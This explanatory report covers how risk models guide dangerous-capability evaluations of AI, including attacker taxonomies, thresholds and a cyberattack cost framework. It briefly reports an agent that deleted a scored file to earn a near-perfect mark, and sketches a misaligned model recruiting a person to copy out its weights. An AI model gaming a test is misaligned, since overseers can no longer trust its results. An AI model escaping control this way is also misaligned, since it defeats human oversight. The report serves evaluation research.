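# How risk models shape AI capability evaluations, and how the results change the risk models

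## Capability tests and the risks they are meant to inform

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do under stated conditions. The results help people decide, for example, whether to release a model, whom to give access to, or which safeguards to add first. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests on general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of the tests concern abilities that could help a person cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or building a weapon.

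*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify which decision depends on a test before they design it. If a test misses a dangerous ability, a company may release a model it should have held back. An overly strict test can keep a useful model off the market, and after a few false alarms people may stop believing the test when a real danger appears. One test is rarely enough for a risk decision, so evaluators combine several into an evaluation suite.

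### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody is steering it towards a particular result. Suppose a teacher worries about a chatbot writing pupils' essays. Capability here is whether the chatbot can write an essay that would pass. Propensity is whether it tends to write the whole essay when a pupil only asked for help with the outline. Risk covers both how likely pupils are to hand in such essays and how much harm it does if they do.

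Evaluators who worry about misuse concentrate on capability, since the harmful intent comes from the user. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed a cautious rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself behaves badly. They also called for separate "alignment evaluations" of a model's propensity to cause harm, which they expected to be the hardest to build because a model that behaves well in one setting may behave differently in another where it has a real opportunity to do harm.

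Much of a model's risk depends on factors outside the model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats capability only as potential for harm. Actual harm also depends on where the model is used, what the user intends and whether a filter catches the output. Gekker and colleagues distinguish absolute risk, which comes directly from the AI system, from marginal risk, which is what the system adds to the risk from other technologies and public information. If pupils can already buy essays online, a chatbot that writes good ones may pose a high absolute risk but a small marginal one.

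Testing for dangerous capabilities became a recognised practice only in 2023. When Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, argued for it in May of that year, researchers already tested models for bias and truthfulness, but very few tests aimed at extreme harm. An early exception came from ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release to see whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves without human help. Shevlane and colleagues wanted such results to inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Companies then wrote that link into safety frameworks, which became standard after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the frameworks as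 nested if-then commitments, in which a company applies certain safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability the company has set in advance. By April 2026 nearly every published framework had thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Disagreement had moved to where the thresholds should lie and whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

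### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of capability test. An evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions and scores the answers, usually by computer. GPQA, a harmless example, consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but Gekker and colleagues point out that a model can pick the right option by guessing or by ruling out the wrong ones. Some evaluators therefore prefer open questions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how a second model grades open answers using a marking scheme written by specialists, and how staff check its grades against those of human experts. Question sets don't reflect how most people use chatbots, and the institute warns against making strong claims based on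 automated tests alone.

In an agent task, the model has to act. The evaluator connects it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, use tools and respond to the results, and gives it a job with many steps. SWE-bench, which developers used widely in 2025, asks the model to change code to fix real problems reported in public software projects. Security evaluators often hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system and check whether the agent can find it, which makes scoring simple. Agents do not always take the route the designer intended. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which the score depended on matching the content of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect mark.

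In expert red teaming, specialists try to find out what they can get a model to do. Red teamers at UK AISI either work through the known steps of a scenario or start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far the model can take it. This gives a more concrete picture than an automated score, but it needs a lot of skilled labour, and testers usually try each scenario only once. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises the practice for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could put the content to use or could have got as far with a web search.

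To find that out, evaluators need a controlled trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) defines one as a randomised trial that measures the causal effect of access to AI on some outcome. A harmless example would be to split volunteers at random into two groups, give one an AI system and the other only a search engine, ask everyone to write the same report, and compare the marks. The groups must be assigned at random because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled. Even then, the results can be distorted if volunteers in the group without AI secretly use a chatbot, or if the developer updates the model halfway through the study.

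Because these methods take very different amounts of time, UK AISI planned in 2024 to use them in stages. Automated tests would come first and take a few days. If they gave a worrying or surprising result, staff would spend one or two weeks investigating it more closely by hand. Serious cases would then go on to full red teaming, and sometimes a trial, over several weeks. This works only if the automated tests catch what the slower methods would have found, and the institute treats whether they do as an open question.

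### What a score depends on

The same model can get very different scores on the same test depending on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to draw out its full ability, for instance by writing better prompts, giving it tools, taking the best of several answers, training it further or removing its refusals. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that such techniques can raise performance about as much as increasing the computing power used for training five- to twentyfold. Users may discover these techniques long after a model's release. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early language model, had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about capability that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim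 about a testing configuration".

Test results also depend on how long the evaluator lets the model work. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and most agent tests cap how many a model may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports the effect of raising the cap on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The estimated length of task that the leading models completed four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A score that is still rising when the evaluator stops the test is therefore only a lower bound, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind these findings, recommends reporting capability as a function of the token budget. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, however, every model stopped improving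 within its usual limit.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if the evaluator tunes the prompts on tasks that appear in the final test. UK AISI therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

A score also has to be compared with a baseline, which is what an actor can do without the AI system under test. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the open-ended biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. A score of 50% would look mediocre without these baselines, but a model that achieved it would have beaten the experts. Whom to measure depends on the risk, so evaluators worried about what amateurs might do need an amateur baseline. They also have to decide whether participants may use the internet, how long they get and how they are rewarded for doing well, since each choice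 can change the baseline.

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the tools they already have. If 30 in 100 volunteers finish a task with a search engine, and 45 in 100 finish it when they also have the AI system, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that outscores experts on a question set may still give little uplift if volunteers ask it the wrong questions or cannot carry out its advice. Organisations define uplift differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Gipiškis and colleagues found that a paper from the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, while UK AISI uses the word for gains by bad actors on harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next.

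Evaluators cannot directly test harmful tasks such as releasing a pathogen, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe or simpler substitute. Shevlane and colleagues describe a mild example from Google DeepMind, a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Evaluators need evidence of how well the game represents manipulation, since getting someone to say a word is very different from getting them to hand over their savings. UK AISI works with domain experts to check its proxies.

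Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them or rule out any capability. A developer can cite a low score on a fairly easy biology test as some evidence that a model could not help much with harder biology. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, developers can no longer make that argument, although a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Companies then typically write harder versions of the test or look for new tasks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

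### From scenario to test and back

To decide which abilities to test, evaluators need a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm with an AI system's help, and how. A risk scenario is one case of a threat model, with a specified actor, target, time frame and outcome. A risk model breaks the threat model into steps and assigns a likelihood to each step and a severity to the outcome. Many writers also call this a "threat model".

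Evaluators seldom get their threat models right at the first attempt. Gekker and colleagues think it is often infeasible to define every threat model in advance, and recommend refining them while the evaluation suite is being developed. UK AISI likewise expects its evaluations and risk models to inform each other. In practice people work on several steps at once, but the order is easy to follow in the example of the teacher and the chatbot.

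1. Name a scenario. The teacher writes it down in concrete terms: a pupil who has not read the set novel hands in a chatbot's essay at the end of term and passes.
2. Find the steps where AI would matter. The pupil needs an argument, quotations to support it and some decent prose. A study guide will supply an argument, but finding quotations without reading the book stops most pupils. That step is a bottleneck, and help with it changes the outcome most.
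3. Build tests. The teacher gives the chatbot last year's essay titles and mixes its answers into a pile of old essays for a colleague to mark. Some of the old essays come from pupils who had relied on a study guide, and their marks serve as the baseline.
4. Read the results. The prose is good, but the chatbot has invented its quotations and the colleague fails every essay. Before relaxing, the teacher tries harder, as a determined pupil would, and uploads the text of the novel. Now the quotations are correct and the essays pass.
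5. Revise the scenario and the suite. Quotations no longer hold anybody up. What remains is the conversation that each pupil has with the teacher about the finished essay, which the teacher had left out of the first scenario. The teacher adds it and plans a test in which a volunteer who has not read the book prepares for that conversation with the chatbot. The old essay titles can go once every new chatbot passes them, and the work starts again from the first step.

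## Naming the actor, the target and the path to harm

The teacher in the essay example knew the pupils, the novel and the deadline. Evaluators who worry about cyberattacks or weapons have to choose among many possible attackers, targets and methods, and their choice determines which abilities they test.

### Threat model, risk scenario and risk model

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm and how, and it covers a class of cases. Gekker and colleagues give two examples. In one, AI helps cybersecurity experts build weapons that only states could build before. In the other, software developers with no security training use AI to make automated attack tools, so many more people have them.

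A risk scenario fills in the details of one case. For the first threat model, Gekker and colleagues imagine an expert with a personal grudge who uses an AI system to write malware comparable to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and attacks a nuclear reactor with it. For the second, they imagine a talented developer who quickly writes advanced ransomware, a program that locks victims' files until they pay, and sells it to several criminals. Neither scenario quantifies the damage or specifies how long the attacker has, and the second doesn't identify any victims.

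A risk model adds the steps, their likelihoods and the severity of the outcome, in words or in numbers. In the ransomware case, the developer has to write a working program, get it past common security software and find buyers. The buyers then have to break into companies and make them pay. If every step has to succeed, one very unlikely step, called the bottleneck, makes the outcome unlikely.

Authors use the terms "threat model" and "risk model" differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to handle severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its "threat modelling" includes estimating the expected damage, so others would call the result a risk model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls the specific case a "threat scenario"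 and reserves "risk modeling" for the wider analysis with probabilities and severities. When a company says it has done threat modelling, readers have to check the work itself to see what it covered.

### What a scenario has to name

The first step is to describe the actor's skill, money, access and motive. Skill determines which steps the actor can already do alone. Money determines how much computing power, equipment and outside help they can buy. It also affects how much ability they can get out of the model, since models often do better with a larger token budget. Access covers networks and laboratories as well as the model. Motive narrows down the target and the method. A ransomware gang wants victims who can pay, and it will move on from a difficult one, while someone with a grudge against an employer may keep trying and may not care about getting caught.

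AI companies differ widely in how much of this they specify. Zhang compared how twelve companies describe attackers in their safety frameworks. Magic, a developer of coding models, describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, who has three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" in its cybersecurity section, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Several companies promise to test models as a realistic attacker would use them, but Zhang points out that nobody can check that promise until the company says which attacker it means.

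The scenario must also specify a target and its defences. Gekker and colleagues follow a decision maker who must choose whether to allow deployment of an AI system that could help developers attack critical infrastructure. This person is responsible for one jurisdiction, so they can exclude nuclear scenarios if it has no nuclear plants. Defences matter because code that basic security software would catch is unlikely to do much damage in a monitored network.

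The risk model then describes the steps from getting hold of the AI model to causing the harm, followed by the outcome and its scale. Companies' thresholds for severe harm differ widely. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's framework sets its line for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but probably not OpenAI's.

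A scenario needs two time frames. One is how long the attacker has, which determines whether they have time to learn, fail and try again. The other is the period the decision covers. Gekker and colleagues describe a decision maker who looks only one year ahead and can therefore ignore a scenario that depends on technology expected in five years.

One of Meta's published scenarios describes the target, the steps and the outcome of an attack, but not the attacker. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, an AI system breaks into a company network that has all its security updates and requires a second proof of identity at login. The system finds sensitive data, gains higher privileges, moves through the network and takes the data or holds it to ransom. The operation costs far less than the same service on the black market, or takes very little time. A test could show whether a model can do all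 this, but the scenario doesn't help in judging who would try it or how much they would gain.

### Two ways of grading attackers

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2024, needed to define attackers because they wanted to know who might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. They used five levels of "operational capacity" (OC):

- OC1: amateur attempts.
- OC2: professional, opportunistic efforts.
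- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- OC4: standard operations by leading institutions with cyber capabilities.
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

Each level comes with assumptions about headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. An OC2 attacker, for instance, is one person who is good at information security and has a few weeks, their own equipment and up to $10,000. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each was for different categories of attacker. RAND used five operational capacities again in a later report on protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI progress.

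A single scale is easy to use, but it works best when skill, money and time rise together. It was also designed to assess theft, and the people most likely to misuse a model may be poor at stealing one. In its framework, which Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind says that the actors who would gain most from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3.

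Zhang's 2026 taxonomy grades attackers on six separate attributes. It is for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot take back a downloaded model or monitor its use, so they have to consider possible attackers before release. The table below shows the two ends of each scale and Zhang's grades for two invented attackers. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory. The second is a group of five criminals who want quick money from cyberattacks.

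| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts existing chatbots | Goes beyond what the field thought possible | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few, doing everything | Institution with 100 or more members | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
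| Infrastructure | Public resources | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The researcher knows the science and mostly needs help with planning and logistics, while the criminals need information about their target and how to attack it. Evaluators would have to test different abilities for each, even though both could be called "moderately capable actors".

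Zhang based the money tiers on what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme. The time tiers have a weaker basis. For terrorism, Zhang used records of how long attackers planned, but for cyberattacks, Zhang used how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed, a median of 14 days in 2025. The cyberattack figures leave out preparation before the break-in, so they probably understate how much time attackers spend.

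The worked examples also show that two people might grade the same attacker differently. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots, but assigns tier 2 for technical sophistication, which is meant for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but they get tier 3, which is meant for attackers who own and control theirs. Evaluators who adopt the scale would ideally publish the reasons for their grades.

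The six attributes leave out motive because Zhang set out to classify the capacities that help an adversary do harm. Both example descriptions mention a motive, but it does not affect the grades. A risk model still needs to include motive, because it can greatly change the likelihood of an attempt. A gang that would never release a pathogen because there is no money in it could receive the same six grades as a cult that would.

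### Environment, source and capability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a broader scheme that the lab developed with Concordia AI. It divides a risk into the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, to identify which combinations could lead to harm. In the ransomware case, the deployment environment might be a coding agent with internet access, the threat source might be a developer who wants money, and the enabling capability might be writing code that evades security software.

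The lab uses this analysis to draw two kinds of line. A red line is an outcome it considers unacceptable. A yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome, and serves as an early warning. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and suitable for routine deployment. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and development or deployment of models in the red zone should be suspended. When the lab tested 18 models in 2025, none crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, however, it could not rule out from the test scores alone that most were in the yellow zone, and said any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling.

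It is useful to analyze the environment separately because it can change while the model stays the same. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. If the same weights are available for download, an attacker can remove the safeguards and work unobserved. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Shanghai work, says that the growth of open models has fundamentally altered the threat model. By late 2025 these models accounted for about a third of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models.

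The scheme has no separate heading for the target or the time frame, so an evaluator who fills in all three parts may still have only a threat model. But it can include non-human threat sources, which the OC levels and Zhang's six attributes were not designed to describe.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls a power station. A novice with this model may still be unable to enter the station's network, or may set off an alarm soon after. An expert might lack only the exploit, as in Gekker and colleagues' first threat model. A state with its own teams of hackers could probably write the exploit anyway, so the model would mainly help it work faster and run more operations at once. The same test result therefore belongs in three risk models, with different likelihoods and perhaps different outcomes, which is why some companies divide their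 threat models by actor. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treats people with basic technical training separately from expert-backed teams. Concern about stronger actors can also remain after extensive testing. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

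Different steps matter when the attacker is an insider. Gekker and colleagues' decision maker is concerned only with developers who already work at the infrastructure they might attack. These developers can program and know the site, so help with programming or with researching the target from outside adds little. They may lack the ability to move undetected from one computer to more important ones, so the evaluation should concentrate on that. Insiders also show why it helps to grade attributes separately. RAND puts them at the same level as cybercrime syndicates, although an insider may have no money and no accomplices. On Zhang's scale, the same person would score low on money and organisation but higher on infrastructure, because of their privileged access.

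A third difficulty is that the model may itself be the actor. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, with "knowingly" used in a very broad sense that includes learned biases. Liu and colleagues separate "uplift" risks, where AI assists a human attacker, from "autonomy" risks, where AI carries out the attack from start to finish. An autonomous attack may still be misuse, because a malicious person may have ordered it. If so, that person is the threat source, and the difference AI makes to what they achieve is still uplift in the usual sense.

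When the model is the source, several items in the scenario change meaning. Its access consists of the permissions, tools and credentials that people have given it. Shah and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted insider, and draw on computer security for ways to limit and monitor what it can do. Motive is harder to fill in. In a misuse scenario the evaluator can assume that somebody wants to do harm, but here the evaluator must also ask whether the model is inclined to do harm, which a capability test cannot settle. Some scenarios have two sources, such as Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the company.

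In the last case there is no culprit to name. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. A scenario for this kind of mistake can describe the conditions that lead to it instead of an attacker. What they call structural risks are harder to describe, because these harms arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented them. Their technical plan leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions.

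Shanghai AI Lab had a related problem when it tested whether several AI agents would cooperate to commit fraud. It classed the danger as systemic and assigned no green, yellow or red zone, because it could not assess the risk from a model's capability alone. An evaluator can still write a scenario for such a harm by describing how it arises, including which systems interact, what each has an incentive to do and who would notice a problem. Tests of a single AI model will cover only a small part of that risk model.

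### Publishing the risk model or keeping it secret

Companies publish little of their risk modelling. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Stelling and colleagues consider xAI's list of five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the only risk model in any of the frameworks.

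None of the twelve companies published likelihood or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms in words, and Nvidia had a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither company applied its ratings to a path from model to harm. No company committed to updating its risk models with what red teamers find.

These scores cover only the frameworks. A company may have a detailed risk model that it hasn't published, or may publish parts of it in the reports that accompany new models. The assessment also checked only whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was. Some of the frameworks have changed since, with new versions from Anthropic and Meta in 2026.

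A serious argument for keeping risk models secret is that an attacker could use one as a plan, since a good model identifies the steps that stop most attackers and where AI would help to get past them. The danger is greatest where this information is hard to find elsewhere, as it may be for some biological weapons. It is smaller for the general stages of a cyberattack, which are already public. The defence company Lockheed Martin has published a seven-stage description, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and the MITRE ATT&CK database catalogues the methods of real attackers in much more detail.

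When a company keeps its risk model secret, outsiders cannot tell whether its tests fit the risk. If it reports that an AI model failed a set of laboratory questions, readers need to know whether the risk model concerns novices or trained biologists, and whether the questions cover a step that would stop them. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly in terms of scientific protocols, while the third version refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". Without the scenarios, a reader cannot work out what would cross the threshold. Zhang accepts that secrecy may reduce the danger from sensitive information, but warns that it makes the quality of evaluations harder to check and the evaluations harder to compare.

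Companies leave out some details that would not help attackers, such as the fact that a test concerns a lone graduate with $1,000 and six months, or the number of deaths that would count as severe harm. They may also be vague to limit their legal liability, not only to avoid helping attackers. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments can create liability, and under California's SB 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework.

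Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish their risk models with dangerous details removed, together with the method, the experts involved and a list of the scenarios they considered, including those they decided not to prioritise. Zhang similarly proposes a public registry of attacker profiles, with sensitive information removed. But a critic would need the removed details to find a missing step or an unrealistic likelihood, so somebody outside the company has to see the full version. Stelling and colleagues want independent experts to review it and to be accountable for their opinions. Anthropic's framework came closest when they assessed it, but the independent validation expected under it covered threats to the security of Anthropic's models, not its risk models for weapons.

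## From a scenario to a set of tests

Once evaluators have a scenario, they still have to decide which tasks to give the model. Gekker and colleagues divide this work into four stages. Evaluators identify the decision that the tests will inform, choose the threat models and risk scenarios, work out which capabilities are critical, and set a threshold for each. Their example is the decision maker from the previous section, who worries that an AI system could help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure.

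### The four stages in one example

The decision maker first settles who will use the results and how. In the example, experts study them before anyone decides whether to deploy the model. An automatic decision would require a clear pass mark for every test, but experts can also use partial results, such as how far a model got before it failed.

At the second stage, the decision maker includes every type of critical infrastructure, but only attackers who already work there as developers. These insiders mainly need help moving from one computer to more important ones, which is known as lateral movement. At the third stage, Gekker and colleagues therefore choose lateral movement combined with the ability to keep running malicious code. At the fourth stage, evaluators set the level at which this combined capability becomes dangerous.

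The table shows how each assumption changes the suite. Some entries spell out consequences that Gekker and colleagues leave implicit.

| Assumption | Tests it removes | Tests it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Experts interpret the results | Few, though a bare pass or fail becomes less useful | Tests that record partial progress |
| The decision covers one jurisdiction and one year | Attacks on infrastructure the jurisdiction lacks, or that depend on later technology | Attacks on systems that operators there use now or will use within the year |
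| All types of infrastructure matter | None | Tests in several kinds of network |
| The attackers are insiders | Researching the target from outside and breaking in | Attacks that start inside the network |
| The attackers can program and know the site | General programming and basic knowledge of the infrastructure | Lateral movement |
| Operators monitor their networks | Writing malicious code that basic security software would stop | Writing code that works while such software is running |

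If the decision maker worried about outsiders instead of insiders, some of the discarded tests would be needed again. Evaluators would have to test whether the model can research a target and get into its network, and basic knowledge of the infrastructure could also become critical. A test suite designed for insiders would not cover these abilities, even if it measured lateral movement well.

### Bottlenecks, hard parts and scaling

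Most threat models involve several capabilities, and evaluators rarely have time to test them all thoroughly. Gekker and colleagues prioritize those that would make a critical difference to an attacker. These are usually bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, or capabilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

The ransomware scenario shows why it helps to look for all three. Suppose a gang has good software but cannot get into well-defended companies, so getting in is the bottleneck. Writing the software may be the hardest part, but the gang can skip it if it can buy the software. Negotiating with a victim is much easier, but one person can only handle a few negotiations at once. An AI system that could handle five hundred would remove a limit on the gang's income, but an evaluator who looked only for difficult tasks would not test for that ability.

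Evaluators also have to decide how broadly to define each capability. Finding flaws in software could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, a shorter account of the same four stages, treats this as a practical question about what evaluators can test efficiently and what the decision maker needs to know.

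### Setting the threshold

In the infrastructure example, a model crosses the threshold if it can, 10% of the time, write code that enables lateral movement and causes damage, such as wiping the server it runs on. This threshold does not cover detection, so an evaluator who used an unprotected network might count attacks that a real operator would stop. Gekker and colleagues also consider a threshold based on whether standard security software would miss the attack, and they suggest testing against the specific security products that infrastructure operators in the jurisdiction use.

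The threshold affects how many attempts the evaluator needs. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 12% chance of failing 20 independent attempts in a row (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The chance of failing every attempt drops below 5% at 29 attempts.

The example has no baseline. If the developers could already succeed in 8% of attempts on their own, a model that succeeded in 10% might add little. If they never succeeded without help, a model that succeeded in 5% could matter a lot, even though it falls below the threshold.

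Gekker and colleagues want thresholds to be reasonably convenient to measure, closely connected to the threat model, and clear enough that experts who look at the results can agree on whether a model has crossed them. Irregular considers this last property crucial, because a disagreement during design does less damage than one after the results are in. By then a company may have a release date and a strong reason to argue that a bad score does not count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes setting and evaluating these thresholds as challenging.

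The suite should include some tests below the threshold, so that evaluators can see a model approaching it. It should also vary details such as the programming language and the type of flaw, and cover each ability with several similar tests in case a model passes one by luck. Designers need to estimate how long the suite will stay useful. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the industry was already redesigning how it measures AI hacking skills.

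Scoring also depends on the threat model. Cybench, a widely used set of security challenges, has two kinds of score. One counts only the challenges that the AI completes without guidance, which suits a scenario where AI acts alone. The other is the average success rate on smaller sub-tasks, which suits a scenario where a person needs help with part of the work, as the insiders do.

Evaluators who skip the earlier stages can end up testing the wrong thing. Several teams have used challenges from CSAW, a student hacking competition, to measure dangerous cyber skills. Gekker and colleagues found that some of these challenges have little to do with security, including one that asks contestants to find a way through a maze.

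### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

Google DeepMind began with records of real attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Sophisticated attacks used to require so much time and expertise that only well-resourced groups could carry them out. If AI automates the stages that require the most time and expertise, many more people could attempt them. The framework tracks the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, an idea borrowed from inflation statistics.

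To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. It also used detailed incident records from the security firm Mandiant and a public database of major attacks. It then selected types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. There were seven:

- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware;
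- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it;
- interception of communications between two parties;
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages;
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that defenders don't yet know about.

Using real cases keeps the team from testing only what it imagines, but the records have gaps. The data on AI use come from how known hacking groups used Gemini, Google's model. Groups that used another company's model, or that Google had not identified, would not appear. The records also reflect what attackers could do with the models of the time, and a future model might make a rare type of attack much more attractive.

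#### How the team found bottlenecks

The team drew up a first list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's records and checked it with a survey. For the survey, the team chose thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and the WannaCry ransomware. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks and estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need at every stage to repeat the attack without AI tools. Seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. The experts then reviewed each other's work and could revise their figures.

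The stages come from Lockheed Martin's public description of a cyberattack. To compare them, the team converted working days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000 a year. It defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) | 9 | 36% |
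| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (achieving the final aim) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Based on these averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would make an attack about 18% cheaper, while one that halved the cost of installation would save less than 2%. But the averages cover only thirteen attacks, so a single case can change them substantially. Excluding SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

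This definition also suits some attackers better than others, since a stage that is easy for a Google security expert may be impossible for a novice. The experts made a second estimate for a sophisticated adversary, but none for a beginner. An evaluator concerned about attackers without security training would need to repeat the exercise for them, and might get a very different list.

Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* looks instead at what limits the number of attacks. It calls a step "rate-limiting" if the step gets much harder as the number of attacks grows. The institute expects a significant increase in attacks only if AI helps with all the rate-limiting steps, defenders benefit less than attackers, and the extra attacks do not provoke a strong response such as retaliation. For instance, AI may help attackers infect computers to send the traffic for a simple denial-of-service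 attack, but they could run out of computers that are easy to infect. The institute considers Google DeepMind's analysis far more detailed than its own, but notes that DeepMind's omits the balance between attack and defence, as well as "softer" skills such as money laundering. A gang that already struggles to launder its income may gain little from cheaper break-ins.

#### Measuring cost, and the first results

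For each bottleneck, Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. They want to combine these measurements into a "cost differential score" for each model. Their published results are mostly success rates, along with a chart of where AI might reduce costs. Converting success rates into a cost differential score requires estimating how much work a solved challenge would save a real attacker, which is a task for numerical risk models.

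The test set had 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs (now Irregular), where Gekker and colleagues developed their four stages. Because the challenges are private, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service, some to avoid detection, and others to reach a broader goal in a simulated network.

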